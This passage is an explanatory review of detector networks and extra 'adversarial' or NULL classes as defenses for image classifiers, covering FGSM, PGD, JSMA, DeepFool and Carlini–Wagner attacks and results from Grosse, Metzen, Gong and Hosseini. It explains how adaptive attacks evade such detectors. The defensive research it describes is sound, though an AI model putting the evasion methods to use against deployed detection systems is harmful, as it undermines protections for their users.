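# Detector networks and an added "adversarial" class as defenses against adversarial examples

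## Adversarial examples and what a detector has to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Typically, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labeled it correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered this weakness in image classifiers, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018). A long contest between attacks and defenses followed. Two related defenses try to recognize altered inputs and reject them. One adds a second network, the detector, which estimates whether an input has been altered. The other retrains the classifier with an extra output class for altered inputs.

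### Perturbation, norm and budget

An image x is a list of n pixel values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier passes x through a series of layers, which compute intermediate values called activations. The last layer outputs one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores, called the logits Z(x), into probabilities that sum to 1. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability.

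The attacker adds a perturbation δ to get x′ = x + δ. If y is the correct label, an untargeted attack needs only C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack needs C(x′) = t for a wrong class t that the attacker picked beforehand. In both cases x′ has to stay close to x, and "close" needs a measure. Three are common:

- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|.
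- The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, however large each change is.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. A budget means little without its norm, because the same change can be small in one norm and large in another. In MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, n = 784. Turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1 in both L2 and L-infinity, while shifting every pixel by 0.25 has an L-infinity size of 0.25 and an L2 size of 7. None of these norms matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), but researchers use them because they are workable approximations.

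*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. If a unit computes the weighted sum w·x, shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel MNIST image with ε = 0.25, the increase is 196 times the average weight size, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range.

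### Five attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies that idea to a whole network. Let J(x, y) be the cost that training minimizes, usually the negative log-probability of the correct class. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one pass of backpropagation to produce an adversarial example. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a shallow softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered test images and a stronger maxout network misclassify 89.4%. The method is crude because it changes every pixel by the full ε, whether or not that helps much.

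The iterated form of FGSM takes many small steps instead of one large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called it the basic iterative method. Each step recomputes the gradient at the current point, moves the pixels by a small α along its sign, and clips the result to keep every pixel within ε of its original value. They set α to 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The perturbations are finer than FGSM's and fool the classifier more often when ε is small or moderate. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that the method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), the name that later papers mostly use.

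The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is an L0 attack: it changes few pixels, but by large amounts. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) computes how each class's output responds to each pixel. A pixel scores well if raising it increases the target class's output and decreases the combined output of all the others; its score is the product of the two effects. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs that meet them together. It alters the best pair, recomputes the scores and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its limit on altered pixels. On MNIST, the attack reached its chosen target 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 32 of the 784.

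*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A linear classifier separates its classes with flat surfaces, so the shortest way out of a class is a straight line to the nearest surface. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to carry the image across the boundary. On one MNIST network, the resulting perturbations were a fifth the size of those from FGSM.

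The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack also searches for a minimal change, but poses the search as a single optimization problem, in its L2 version

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( [largest Zᵢ(x′) over all i ≠ t] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is distance. The second, f, measures how far the target class t's logit is below the highest logit of any other class. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 9, f is 5, and gradient descent works to close that gap. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum of 0 as soon as the two logits are equal, and from then on only the distance term has an effect, moving the image back toward the original. A larger κ requires the target's logit to exceed the others by at least κ, which yields high-confidence adversarial examples. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to distance. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too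 large, the image moves further than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find c by binary search. In their tests they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 gradient steps each, so a single image could take 200,000 steps, compared with one for FGSM.

Using logits rather than probabilities matters a great deal for attacks on detectors. Probabilities are nearly flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the class boundary. For one loss built on them, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places. Because logits change almost linearly between the two, one value of c can work throughout. The attack can also use any f that gradient descent can handle, including one with a detector inside it.

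### From correcting to rejecting

The first defenses aimed to make the classifier label altered inputs correctly, and they did badly. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a second copy of the network on the softened outputs of the first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but the later C&W attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data, helped more. Szegedy's group had already tried it, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, and FGSM is a weak attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily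 Detected* that no defense had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that recent work had turned to detecting them because of this difficulty. They counted ten detection schemes in seven papers over about a year.

To reject an adversarial image, a system only has to recognize that something is wrong with it, not work out what it originally showed. This is enough for some uses. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of partly autonomous machines that could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human, warning them that someone might be manipulating the system.

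A detector can only learn to spot perturbations if they have something in common, and researchers did not agree on why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy's group had guessed that they form dense "pockets" of rare inputs throughout the space of images. Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear explanation because the ordinary signal w·x also grows with the number of pixels. They proposed instead that class boundaries lie close to the data and are slightly tilted against it. None of these accounts guarantees a signature that a second network could pick up, but early detectors found one, with detection rates near 100%.

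### Two designs

The added class is the simpler design to describe. The defender trains a classifier on N ordinary classes, attacks it to make an altered copy of every training image, and labels all these copies N+1. The defender then trains a new classifier on the clean and altered images together. This classifier rejects an input by assigning it to class N+1. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse and colleagues call the extra class the outlier class and use it for adversarial examples from different attacks.

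Adding a detector network does not change the classifier. Metzen and colleagues train the classifier as usual, generate an adversarial version of each training image, and freeze the classifier's weights. Then they train a small second network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, using equal numbers of each. Its output, p_adv, is an estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial. The detector can take as input the image itself or, as in their work, the activations at some layer of the classifier.

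Retraining a classifier with an added class can change its behavior on every input, so accuracy on ordinary images may suffer. If the classifier is instead frozen and paired with a detector, an input that passes the detector gets the same label as before, and honest users are affected only by false alarms. The defender can also trade false alarms against missed attacks by moving the threshold on p_adv. The added class, in its plain form, has no adjustable threshold and flags an input only when its output is higher than the other N.

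An added class and a separate detector also differ for the attacker. With an added class, the attacker still faces a single classifier. A targeted attack aimed at one of the ordinary wrong classes already avoids the added class, N+1, because the target class must score higher than every other class. With a separate detector, the attacker must fool two networks and find a way to combine them in the attack.

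### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a defended system succeeds when the system both misclassifies the input and accepts it. With a detector, the classifier has to give a wrong label while p_adv stays under the threshold. With an added class, the output has to be neither the correct class nor class N+1, which is how Grosse and colleagues count errors. If the detector flags a misclassified input, the defense has done its job. If the perturbation fails to change the label, the attack has failed whatever the detector does. (An attacker who merely wants to trigger rejections, so that a machine keeps stopping, falls outside this definition.)

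Two rates describe a detector. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Detection rates need careful interpretation because papers define "adversarial input" differently. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, apply the word "adversarial" to every image an attack produces, including those the classifier still gets right.

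The share of a detector's alarms that are real attacks depends on how common attacks are, as well as on its detection and false positive rates. Suppose a system receives 1,000 clean inputs and 10 adversarial ones, and its detector has a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. On average, it flags 9.8 of the adversarial inputs and 50 of the clean ones, so about one alarm in six is a real attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% reduces the false alarms to 10, and about half the alarms are then real. Attacks on most systems are probably rarer than one input in a hundred, which would make the share lower.

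Test sets usually contain as many adversarial images as clean ones, which hides this problem. On a balanced set, the same detector would score 96.5% accuracy, and 95% of its alarms would be real. Accuracy alone is an even worse summary. A detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms scores 60% on a balanced set, and so does one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean images. The first has some use, but the second would be impossible to deploy. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting both the detection rate and the false positive rate, or at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

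### What the attacker knows

The false positive rate depends on the detector and the clean data. The detection rate depends on the attack as well, so it means little until one knows what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the bare classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
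- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and can use them to evade classifier and detector at once.

The first attacker produces a fixed attack, meaning one computed without regard to the detector. Metzen and colleagues call this attacker a static adversary. The other two can mount adaptive attacks, designed against the whole defended system. An attacker who has the parameters usually follows gradients through both the detector and the classifier. An attacker at the middle level can train a substitute detector on similar data and attack that instead. The result often works against the real detector too, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property known as transferability.

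Metzen and colleagues say that assuming the attacker has the detector's parameters is stronger than assuming access to the classifier alone, because a system must often show users its predictions but can keep the detector's verdict internal. This is a reasonable point about deployment, but it makes the defense depend on secrecy. The limited-knowledge test measures how much protection that secrecy provides. The near-perfect detection rates that first made the problem look easy came from fixed attacks, which are the weakest attacks a detector can face.

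## A classifier with an added class for adversarial inputs

The extra class was in use before it was applied to adversarial examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried it against "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to a person but which a network labels as a familiar object with near-total confidence. They made these images with an evolutionary algorithm that mutated images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class, without starting from a photograph. To defend against them, they collected such images, labeled them all as class n+1, and retrained the network.

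Adding a class for fooling images did not work on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 fooling images into an eleventh class and retrained the network. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of them to the class and retrained again, continuing through 15 iterations. By the end, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognizable images that the latest network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

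The remedy worked better on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After one retraining with 9,000 fooling images, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that their generator's patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. They also gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator, and it put 45 of them in the extra class. So the network had learned to recognize this generator's images, which is less useful against an attacker who can switch to another generator.

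### Do adversarial inputs come from a different distribution?

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, by Grosse and colleagues (February 2017), briefly argues that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from a classifier's training data, whatever attack produced them. This argument gives a reason to expect more from an extra class.

For a single class, such as the digit 3, D_real is the true distribution of images, and D_train is the approximation that the classifier learns from a finite number of examples. D_adv is the distribution of adversarial images made from 3s. An altered 3 is still a 3, so D_adv is compatible with D_real. But D_adv must differ from D_train, because otherwise the classifier would label the adversarial images correctly, and by definition it does not. A consistent statistical test, whose probability of detecting any difference approaches 1 as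 the samples grow, can therefore distinguish D_adv from D_train.

Three limitations weaken this conclusion. D_train is the distribution the classifier has learned, which nobody can sample from, so in practice the test compares adversarial images with the training images. The argument also sets no minimum size for the difference, which could be too small to detect with a sample of any realistic size. Finally, D_adv depends on the attack, so a difference that is large for three or four known attacks may not be large for a new one, especially if the attacker is trying to make it small.

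Grosse and colleagues found that some attacks moved images much further from the training data than others. They measured the distance between sets of images with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two sets' average values for any function in a chosen family. Clean MNIST test images were 0.105 away from the training images. FGSM at ε = 0.275 increased the distance to 0.603, but JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels per image, increased it only to 0.14. An attack on decision trees, which changed about one pixel, gave 0.1, about the same as clean images. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306. The measure therefore responds to unusual images in general, and an attack can succeed without making its images unusual.

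The formal test showed the same pattern. Grosse and colleagues ran it 200 times for each setting and called an attack confidently detected if every run rejected the hypothesis that the two samples had the same source. On MNIST, confident detection required 50 adversarial images for FGSM and 100 for JSMA, but 500 were not enough for the decision-tree attack. (Sorting images by the label the model had wrongly given them did not help on MNIST either, though sorting by their original label did.) The decision-tree attack targeted a much simpler model than a neural network, but the argument was supposed to hold for any model.

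A more basic limitation is that a batch test can detect a problem in a batch but cannot identify the input responsible. The test also loses power when an attacker mixes a few adversarial inputs with many clean ones, and an attacker who needs only one misclassified image may never submit enough adversarial inputs for the test to work. Grosse and colleagues therefore moved detection into the classifier, which evaluates each input separately.

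### Filling the outlier class

Grosse and colleagues trained the second classifier, which has the outlier class, on batches that were two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial. They computed the adversarial images once, against the first classifier, and did not recompute them as the second one learned. The outlier class therefore contains images made to fool the first classifier, which the defender then discards.

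To evaluate the second classifier, they attacked it directly using test images. FGSM has no target class. For JSMA, they targeted the class with the second-highest confidence, or the next most likely class if that was the outlier class. If an altered input still got its correct label, they counted it as neither a detection nor an error.

The MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The adversarial training examples came from FGSM at ε = 0.275 and from JSMA with up to 200 altered pixels. The table gives the main results for attacks used to train the outlier class and for other attacks.

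| Attack on the finished classifier | Outlier class trained on this attack? | Detected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | Yes | 99.78% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | Yes | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | Yes | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | No, only on JSMA | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | No, only on JSMA | 96.6% | 2.95% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | No, only on FGSM | 9.63% | 90.37% |

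When the classifier was trained on the same attack used to test it, it put almost every FGSM image in the adversarial class, including images with stronger or somewhat weaker perturbations than the training examples. It did worse against JSMA. About one attack in six made it output a wrong digit, even though the training set included JSMA images with far more altered pixels than the attacker was allowed.

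Adding the class lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The classifier put about 0.5% of clean images in the outlier class. Many of the clean digits it got wrong went there when the class was trained on JSMA examples, but few did when it was trained on FGSM examples. Grosse and colleagues took this to suggest that FGSM images lie well away from the clean data, whereas JSMA images lie between the ordinary classes. If so, a class that catches JSMA images must also cover a region that contains some unusual clean digits.

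### An asymmetry between attacks

The lower half of the table matters more to a defender, who cannot choose the attack. An outlier class trained on JSMA images caught 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275, but one trained on FGSM images caught only 9.63% of JSMA images. The classifier misclassified almost all the rest, so it was only slightly more robust than one with no outlier class.

FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, including those in the plain background of an MNIST digit, so a network can probably learn to recognize FGSM images from the background alone. JSMA leaves most of the background untouched, so a network trained on JSMA images has to learn something less obvious, which seems to help it recognize FGSM images too. Grosse and colleagues left the explanation open and suggested studying whether outlier classes generalize from more optimal attacks to less optimal ones.

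They also concluded that a defender does not necessarily need to know the attack in advance. This is true if the defender has trained on an attack at least as strong as the one the attacker will use. But an attack stronger than JSMA might get past a class trained on JSMA, just as JSMA got past one trained on FGSM. Even FGSM, the weaker attack, became a problem at low strength, with 20.8% errors at ε = 0.1. They noted that, in theory, filling the outlier class with samples from the whole input space outside the ordinary classes would remove the need for any assumption about the attacker. They called this infeasible in practice, and for 784 pixels it plainly is.

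### Malware and medical data

The results were worse outside MNIST. DREBIN is a collection of 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious. Grosse and colleagues reduced its features to 955 binary features, each recording whether an application has some property. Before the defense, JSMA caused misclassification in 99.99% of cases by changing 2.3 features on average. After retraining with an outlier class, it succeeded just as often but had to change up to 5.8 features. Grosse and colleagues report this as a 150% increase in how much the attacker must change, but 5.8 features is still only 0.6% of the total.

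How much those extra features would hinder a real malware author is unclear. In the experiment, the attack could change any feature, whereas a real author has to keep the program working and malicious. Some of the changes may be impossible under that constraint, in which case the defense is more effective than the success rate suggests. The FGSM results are even less informative, because FGSM produces fractional values that no application could have and that a one-line check would reject.

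In another DREBIN experiment, Grosse and colleagues tested whether the binary data was why the defense had failed. They wrote a deliberately weaker version of JSMA, which had to change 6.6 features on average to fool the undefended network, and trained an outlier class on its output. The weaker attack then failed every time, even with up to 90 changes allowed, whereas the defense had stopped nothing on the same data when the attack was stronger.

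The third dataset, MicroRNA, has 3,966 blood-serum samples, some from breast-cancer patients, with five measurements each. Only FGSM was useful here, since JSMA fooled the model in just 40% of cases. Grosse and colleagues first tried logistic regression, a linear model. At ε = 1.0 (scaled to how much each measurement varies), the model's error rate on attacked inputs was 95.7% before the defense and 87.2% after it, with 6.7% detected. Adding the class also reduced clean accuracy from about 95.4% to 93.4%. They attributed the weak results to the model's limited capacity, which is plausible. A linear model gives each class one convex region, so if altered inputs lie on both sides of the clean data, no single region can contain them all without also covering the clean data in between.

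A neural network with only four hidden units did much better, with 0.7% errors at the same ε. Its errors were lowest at ε = 0.8 and 1.0, the strengths it had trained on, and peaked at 10.4% at ε = 0.4, so attackers would have done better by weakening their attack.

### Tests with a substitute model

Grosse and colleagues then tested transferred attacks, which are computed on a substitute for the defended model. Such attacks had beaten adversarial training and defensive distillation. In some cases, these defenses had made a model's gradients useless to an attacker without correcting the model's mistakes, but a substitute still has useful gradients. To make the test harder for the defense, they gave the attacker the defender's own training data.

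The outlier class worked well against transferred attacks on MNIST. The error rate was 2.7% on JSMA images made on a substitute without an outlier class and 6.7% on those made on a substitute with one, compared with 16.22% for the direct attack. The model also caught all FGSM images made at ε = 0.275 on the substitute without an outlier class. Transferred attacks did worse than direct ones, which is evidence that the defense did not work only by making the gradients less useful to attackers, because in that case transferred attacks should have done better.

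A test with a plain substitute is weaker evidence of robustness. A plain substitute trained on the defender's data is close to a copy of the first classifier, whose adversarial examples filled the outlier class, so the defended model was tested on examples similar to those it had trained on. On DREBIN, adversarial examples from the plain substitute had an error rate of 0.8%, and 98.6% were detected. When the attacker gave the substitute its own outlier class, the error rate rose to 35.8% and detection fell to 47.1%. On MicroRNA, the worst error rate for logistic regression under transferred attacks was 88%.

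### Access to the model is not the same as a strong attack

In the main tests of the outlier class, the attacks used the defended classifier's parameters, including the weights that compute the score for class N+1. The attacker therefore had perfect-knowledge access, and the high scores were not due to fixed attacks. The tests were weak because of how the attacks used that access.

FGSM is poorly suited to attacking a classifier with an added outlier class because it does not steer away from that class. It follows the gradient of J = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. For any wrong class k, the derivative of J with respect to the logit Z_k is p_k, that class's current probability. FGSM therefore pushes hardest toward the most probable wrong class, and it treats the outlier class, N+1, as a wrong class like any other. If a defended network gives an image of a 3 a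 probability of 0.90 for "3", 0.08 for the outlier class and 0.01 for "8", the attack gives the outlier class eight times as much weight as "8". It may then push the image into the one class that the attacker has to avoid, and the experiment will record a detection.

JSMA does not have this flaw, because Grosse and colleagues gave it an ordinary class as its target. It was also the attack that caused real trouble on MNIST. But it picks pixels greedily, a pair at a time, so when it fails on an image, another small perturbation might still have worked. The 83.76% detection rate against JSMA is therefore only an upper bound on the defense's robustness.

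By May 2017 Carlini and Wagner had evaded the outlier class with an optimization-based attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote to their paper, adding that such attacks take more computation.

### A NULL class with graded labels

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues proposed a similar class, called NULL, a month after Grosse and colleagues, in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017). They thought that a classifier trained to reject every perturbed input, however small the perturbation, would also reject clean inputs, because real test data always differs a little from the training data. They therefore made the label depend on how much the image had changed.

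They train the classifier briefly on clean data, then run a greedy attack on a validation set and record how many pixels it must change to flip each label. If the attack flips the labels of half the images by changing fewer than 5% of their pixels, then an image with 5% of its pixels altered gets a NULL probability of 0.5. The remaining probability goes mostly to the correct class. With ten digits and the setting they used for MNIST, the training target would be 0.5 for NULL, 0.45 for the correct digit and about 0.006 for each of the others. The NULL probability rises with the number of altered pixels, from near 0 for a barely altered image, which keeps nearly all its weight on the correct digit, to near 1 for a heavily altered one.

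Training then alternates at random between clean images and adversarial ones, which are generated against the current classifier instead of a discarded one. The attack that generates them spreads its target probability evenly over the ordinary classes and puts none on NULL, so unlike FGSM it does not push images toward NULL. Both changes seem to improve on the original procedure. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. With the defense, it was 99.46% on MNIST, compared with 99.35% for the same network without it, and 97.37% on a set of German traffic signs, compared with 97.77%.

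Hosseini and colleagues tested the defense only against attackers without the model's parameters. Some could query the classifier and see its labels, while the others had only a small set of labeled images, 150 for MNIST and 250 for traffic signs. Without the defense, an attacker who could not query the classifier could still make it give MNIST images a chosen wrong label 66% of the time with a perturbation of 10% of the maximum, and 78% at 20%. With the NULL class, the transfer rate on MNIST was zero in every setting they tried. On traffic signs, it was near zero for attacks that changed few pixels and below 10% for L-infinity attacks. The remaining errors came from moderate perturbations, because the classifier usually labeled slightly altered signs correctly and heavily altered ones NULL. Querying the classifier helped attackers little, because it labeled most queries NULL, which revealed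 almost nothing about the boundaries between the ordinary classes.

These numbers are better than those for the outlier class, but they come from an easier test. Grosse and colleagues let the attacker use the defended model's gradients, and that direct attack did the most damage. Hosseini and colleagues trained their classifier more carefully but never tested it against such an attacker. Their results support using a NULL class in a system whose parameters stay secret, but don't show what happens if the parameters leak.

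### Background classes

A defender can also fill the extra class without generating adversarial examples. McCoyd and Wagner proposed a background class as a defense in 2018, which contains ordinary images of things outside the N classes. A large and varied collection is meant to occupy the space around the real classes, leaving less room for adversarial examples. Because no attack produces the training images, the class cannot overfit to the patterns left by one attack. However, the background images may have little in common with adversarial images that are very close to a genuine digit.

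*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested such a class against attackers who start with an image unrelated to the classifier's task and alter it until the classifier assigns it to a class of their choosing. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. The defense combined adversarial training with a separate background class of 5,000 images for each added source, such as ImageNet or a set of random photographs. Background classes built from ImageNet or from VOC12, another photograph collection, also rejected unaltered images from other sources well. Against PGD attacks, adding a source to the training data sharply reduced the success of adversarial examples made from images of that source.

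## A separate classifier that looks at the image

Adding an adversarial class requires the defender to retrain the classifier. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) left the classifier as it was and trained a second network to screen its inputs. This detector is a binary classifier that takes the raw pixels and estimates whether someone has altered them. It uses neither the first network's activations nor its output. The paper was released in April 2017, and a five-page version appeared in 2023 in *aiDM '23*, the proceedings of a workshop on AI for data management.

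Because the detector is a preprocessing step, a defender can put it in front of a system already running. Gong and colleagues saw this as its advantage over adversarial training and distillation, and wrote that the detector needs no assumptions about the model it protects. That is true of the detector's design but less true of its training, because it learns from altered images made by attacking that model.

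### Four steps

The experiment went as follows:

1. Train the classifier on clean images, then attack it to make an adversarial copy of every training image and every test image.
2. Mix the clean training images, labeled 0, with their adversarial copies, labeled 1, and train the detector on the mixture.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on the clean test images and on the adversarial ones, separately.
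4. Attack the detector itself, starting from both sets of test images, and measure its accuracy again. Gong and colleagues called this the second-round attack.

The experiments used FGSM and a targeted version, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives the share of images each network labeled correctly.

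| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, clean images | 99.14% | 82.79% | 93.78% |
| Classifier, adversarial images | 2.13% | 15.00% | 24.53% |
| Detector, clean images | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Detector, adversarial images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector, clean images after the second round | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Detector, adversarial images after the second round | 100% | 100% | 100% |

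The detector's results are rounded to whole percentages, so its false positive rate could be almost 0.5% even where its score on clean images is 100%. If one input in a thousand were an attack, that rate would produce about five false alarms for every attack.

On SVHN, the classifier still labeled about a quarter of the attacked images correctly, and the detector flagged those along with the rest. These images would not count as successful attacks under the definition used for the outlier class. The detector was evidently responding to the alteration, whether or not the alteration had changed the label.

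Gong and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on clean images was always near 100%, while accuracy on adversarial images was near 100% in some training runs and near 0% in all the others.

### The second-round attack

The detector is a neural network, so one would expect it to have adversarial examples of its own. Gong and colleagues wrote that their approach would be seriously flawed if such examples fooled the detector, but they concluded from the results that it was robust.

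A gradient-sign attack increases a network's loss on the correct answer, so it has opposite effects on the detector's output for clean and adversarial images. For a clean image, the detector's loss is −log(1 − p_adv), where p_adv is its estimated probability that the image is adversarial. Increasing this loss increases p_adv. The attack therefore made the detector flag clean images as adversarial, and its accuracy on them fell to between 0% and 1%. Gong and colleagues did not consider this a problem because their aim was to block adversarial images. Attacking clean images in this way also doesn't help an attacker who wants to get past the detector.

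Only the other half tested evasion. For an image that is already adversarial, the correct label is "adversarial" and the loss is −log p_adv, so increasing the loss lowers p_adv, which is what an attacker needs. The detector still flagged all the images, and the claim of robustness is based on this result.

But the second round started from images computed against the classifier alone, which the detector already recognized almost perfectly, and then altered them against the detector alone. It was not a search for a small change to the original image that would both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Suppose both alterations move every pixel by 0.03. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, each pixel ends up either back at its original value or 0.06 away from it. The original image comes back only if the second alteration reverses the first at every pixel, which also undoes the attack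 on the classifier. Otherwise the image still carries a pattern of gradient-sign noise, and some of its pixels have moved twice as far as before.

An attacker could instead start from the clean image, which the detector accepts, and move it toward a wrong class while keeping p_adv low. Carlini and Wagner did this a month later and evaded the detector every time. Gong and colleagues had planned to check whether images that got past the detector still fooled the classifier, but none got past.

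The results on clean images are a reason for doubt. A small gradient step may reverse the detector's classification of nearly any clean image, which would make the detector about as fragile as other neural networks, at least in that direction. Or the detector may flag any image with gradient-sign noise, regardless of the noise's purpose. That would explain both halves of the test, since both add such noise. Adding random noise of the same size to clean images would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Gong and colleagues report no such control.

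### Smaller perturbations get through

Gong and colleagues were more skeptical about how far the detector would generalize. For CIFAR-10, they trained it on FGSM images with ε = 0.03 and tested it at several values of ε. It caught 100% of the images at ε = 0.3 and 0.1, 99.97% at 0.03, and 0.30% at 0.01. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.96% throughout. They found similar behavior on MNIST and SVHN.

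So an attacker who knew nothing about this detector could defeat it with a weaker version of the same attack, provided that the weaker version still fooled the classifier. Gong and colleagues do not give the classifier's accuracy at ε = 0.01. On the 0–255 pixel scale, 0.01 is about 2.6, and Metzen and colleagues used budgets of 1 to 4 in their L-infinity attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Perturbations of this size are therefore probably large enough to cause misclassifications, though some classifiers will resist them better than others.

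Metzen and colleagues found the same one-way pattern with detectors that read activations instead of pixels. These detectors generalized reasonably well from small perturbations to large ones but poorly from large to small. Gong and colleagues described the pattern by suggesting that the adversarial images made with a small ε are a superset of those made with a larger one. This is better read as a claim that a detector trained to recognize weak perturbations can also recognize strong ones. The superset claim can't be literally true, because an image whose pixels have moved by 0.01 is not one whose pixels have moved by 0.03.

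To fix this, the defender could train the detector on several values of ε, as Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed for adversarial training. The training only has to cover values large enough to fool the classifier, but the smallest effective perturbation depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an undefended classifier with an average L2 change of only 0.169. FGSM at ε = 0.03 changes 3,072 color values by 0.03 each, which gives an L2 change of about 1.66, roughly ten times as much. FGSM at ε = 0.01, which this detector missed, still gives an L2 change of 0.55.

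Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and trained it on images from their own attack. On MNIST it detected new images from that attack with 98% accuracy, even though the attack makes much finer changes than FGSM. On CIFAR-10, reaching a detection rate of 70% meant accepting a false positive rate of 40%. These were fixed attacks that ignored the detector. (Carlini and Wagner wrote that the original work claimed no robustness on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues did report near-perfect results there.)

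### FGSM and JSMA

The detector's accuracy also depended on which attack it was trained on. After training on FGSM images, it recognized over 99% of new FGSM images but did badly on JSMA images. After training on JSMA images, it did badly on FGSM images, whereas the outlier class in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* had worked well on FGSM after training on JSMA. Training on a mixture of the two attacks gave over 99% accuracy on both. FGSM and its targeted version didn't need to be mixed, since a detector trained on either one worked on the other.

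Gong and colleagues compared FGSM and JSMA images to two separate datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A network trained on one would do poorly on the other, but a network trained on both would do well on both. They extended the comparison to clean and adversarial images, which they took to be two entirely different datasets that happen to look alike, and their title comes from this idea. They conceded that calling two datasets "far away" from each other is vague without a definition of distance, and the comparison mostly restates the results. It does fit their finding that the detector had enough capacity for both attacks and lacked only the examples.

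Mixed training works when the defender has examples of every attack that will be used. The experiment does not show how well a detector trained on both attacks would detect a third, and there is little reason to expect it to do well, since detectors trained on only one of the two attacks failed on the other.

Gong and colleagues thought adversarial training had the same weakness. They altered images along the FGSM direction and a random direction at right angles to it, by up to 0.5 in each, and plotted how a classifier labeled the results. Adversarial training corrected the labels mostly in a band along the FGSM direction. The classifier still mislabeled some altered images outside that band, so an attacker could find one by adding some of the random direction to an FGSM perturbation. The plots cover only a few images and concern the classifier, not the detector, but they suggest that training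 on one attack protects against a narrow range of perturbations.

### What the detector had probably learned

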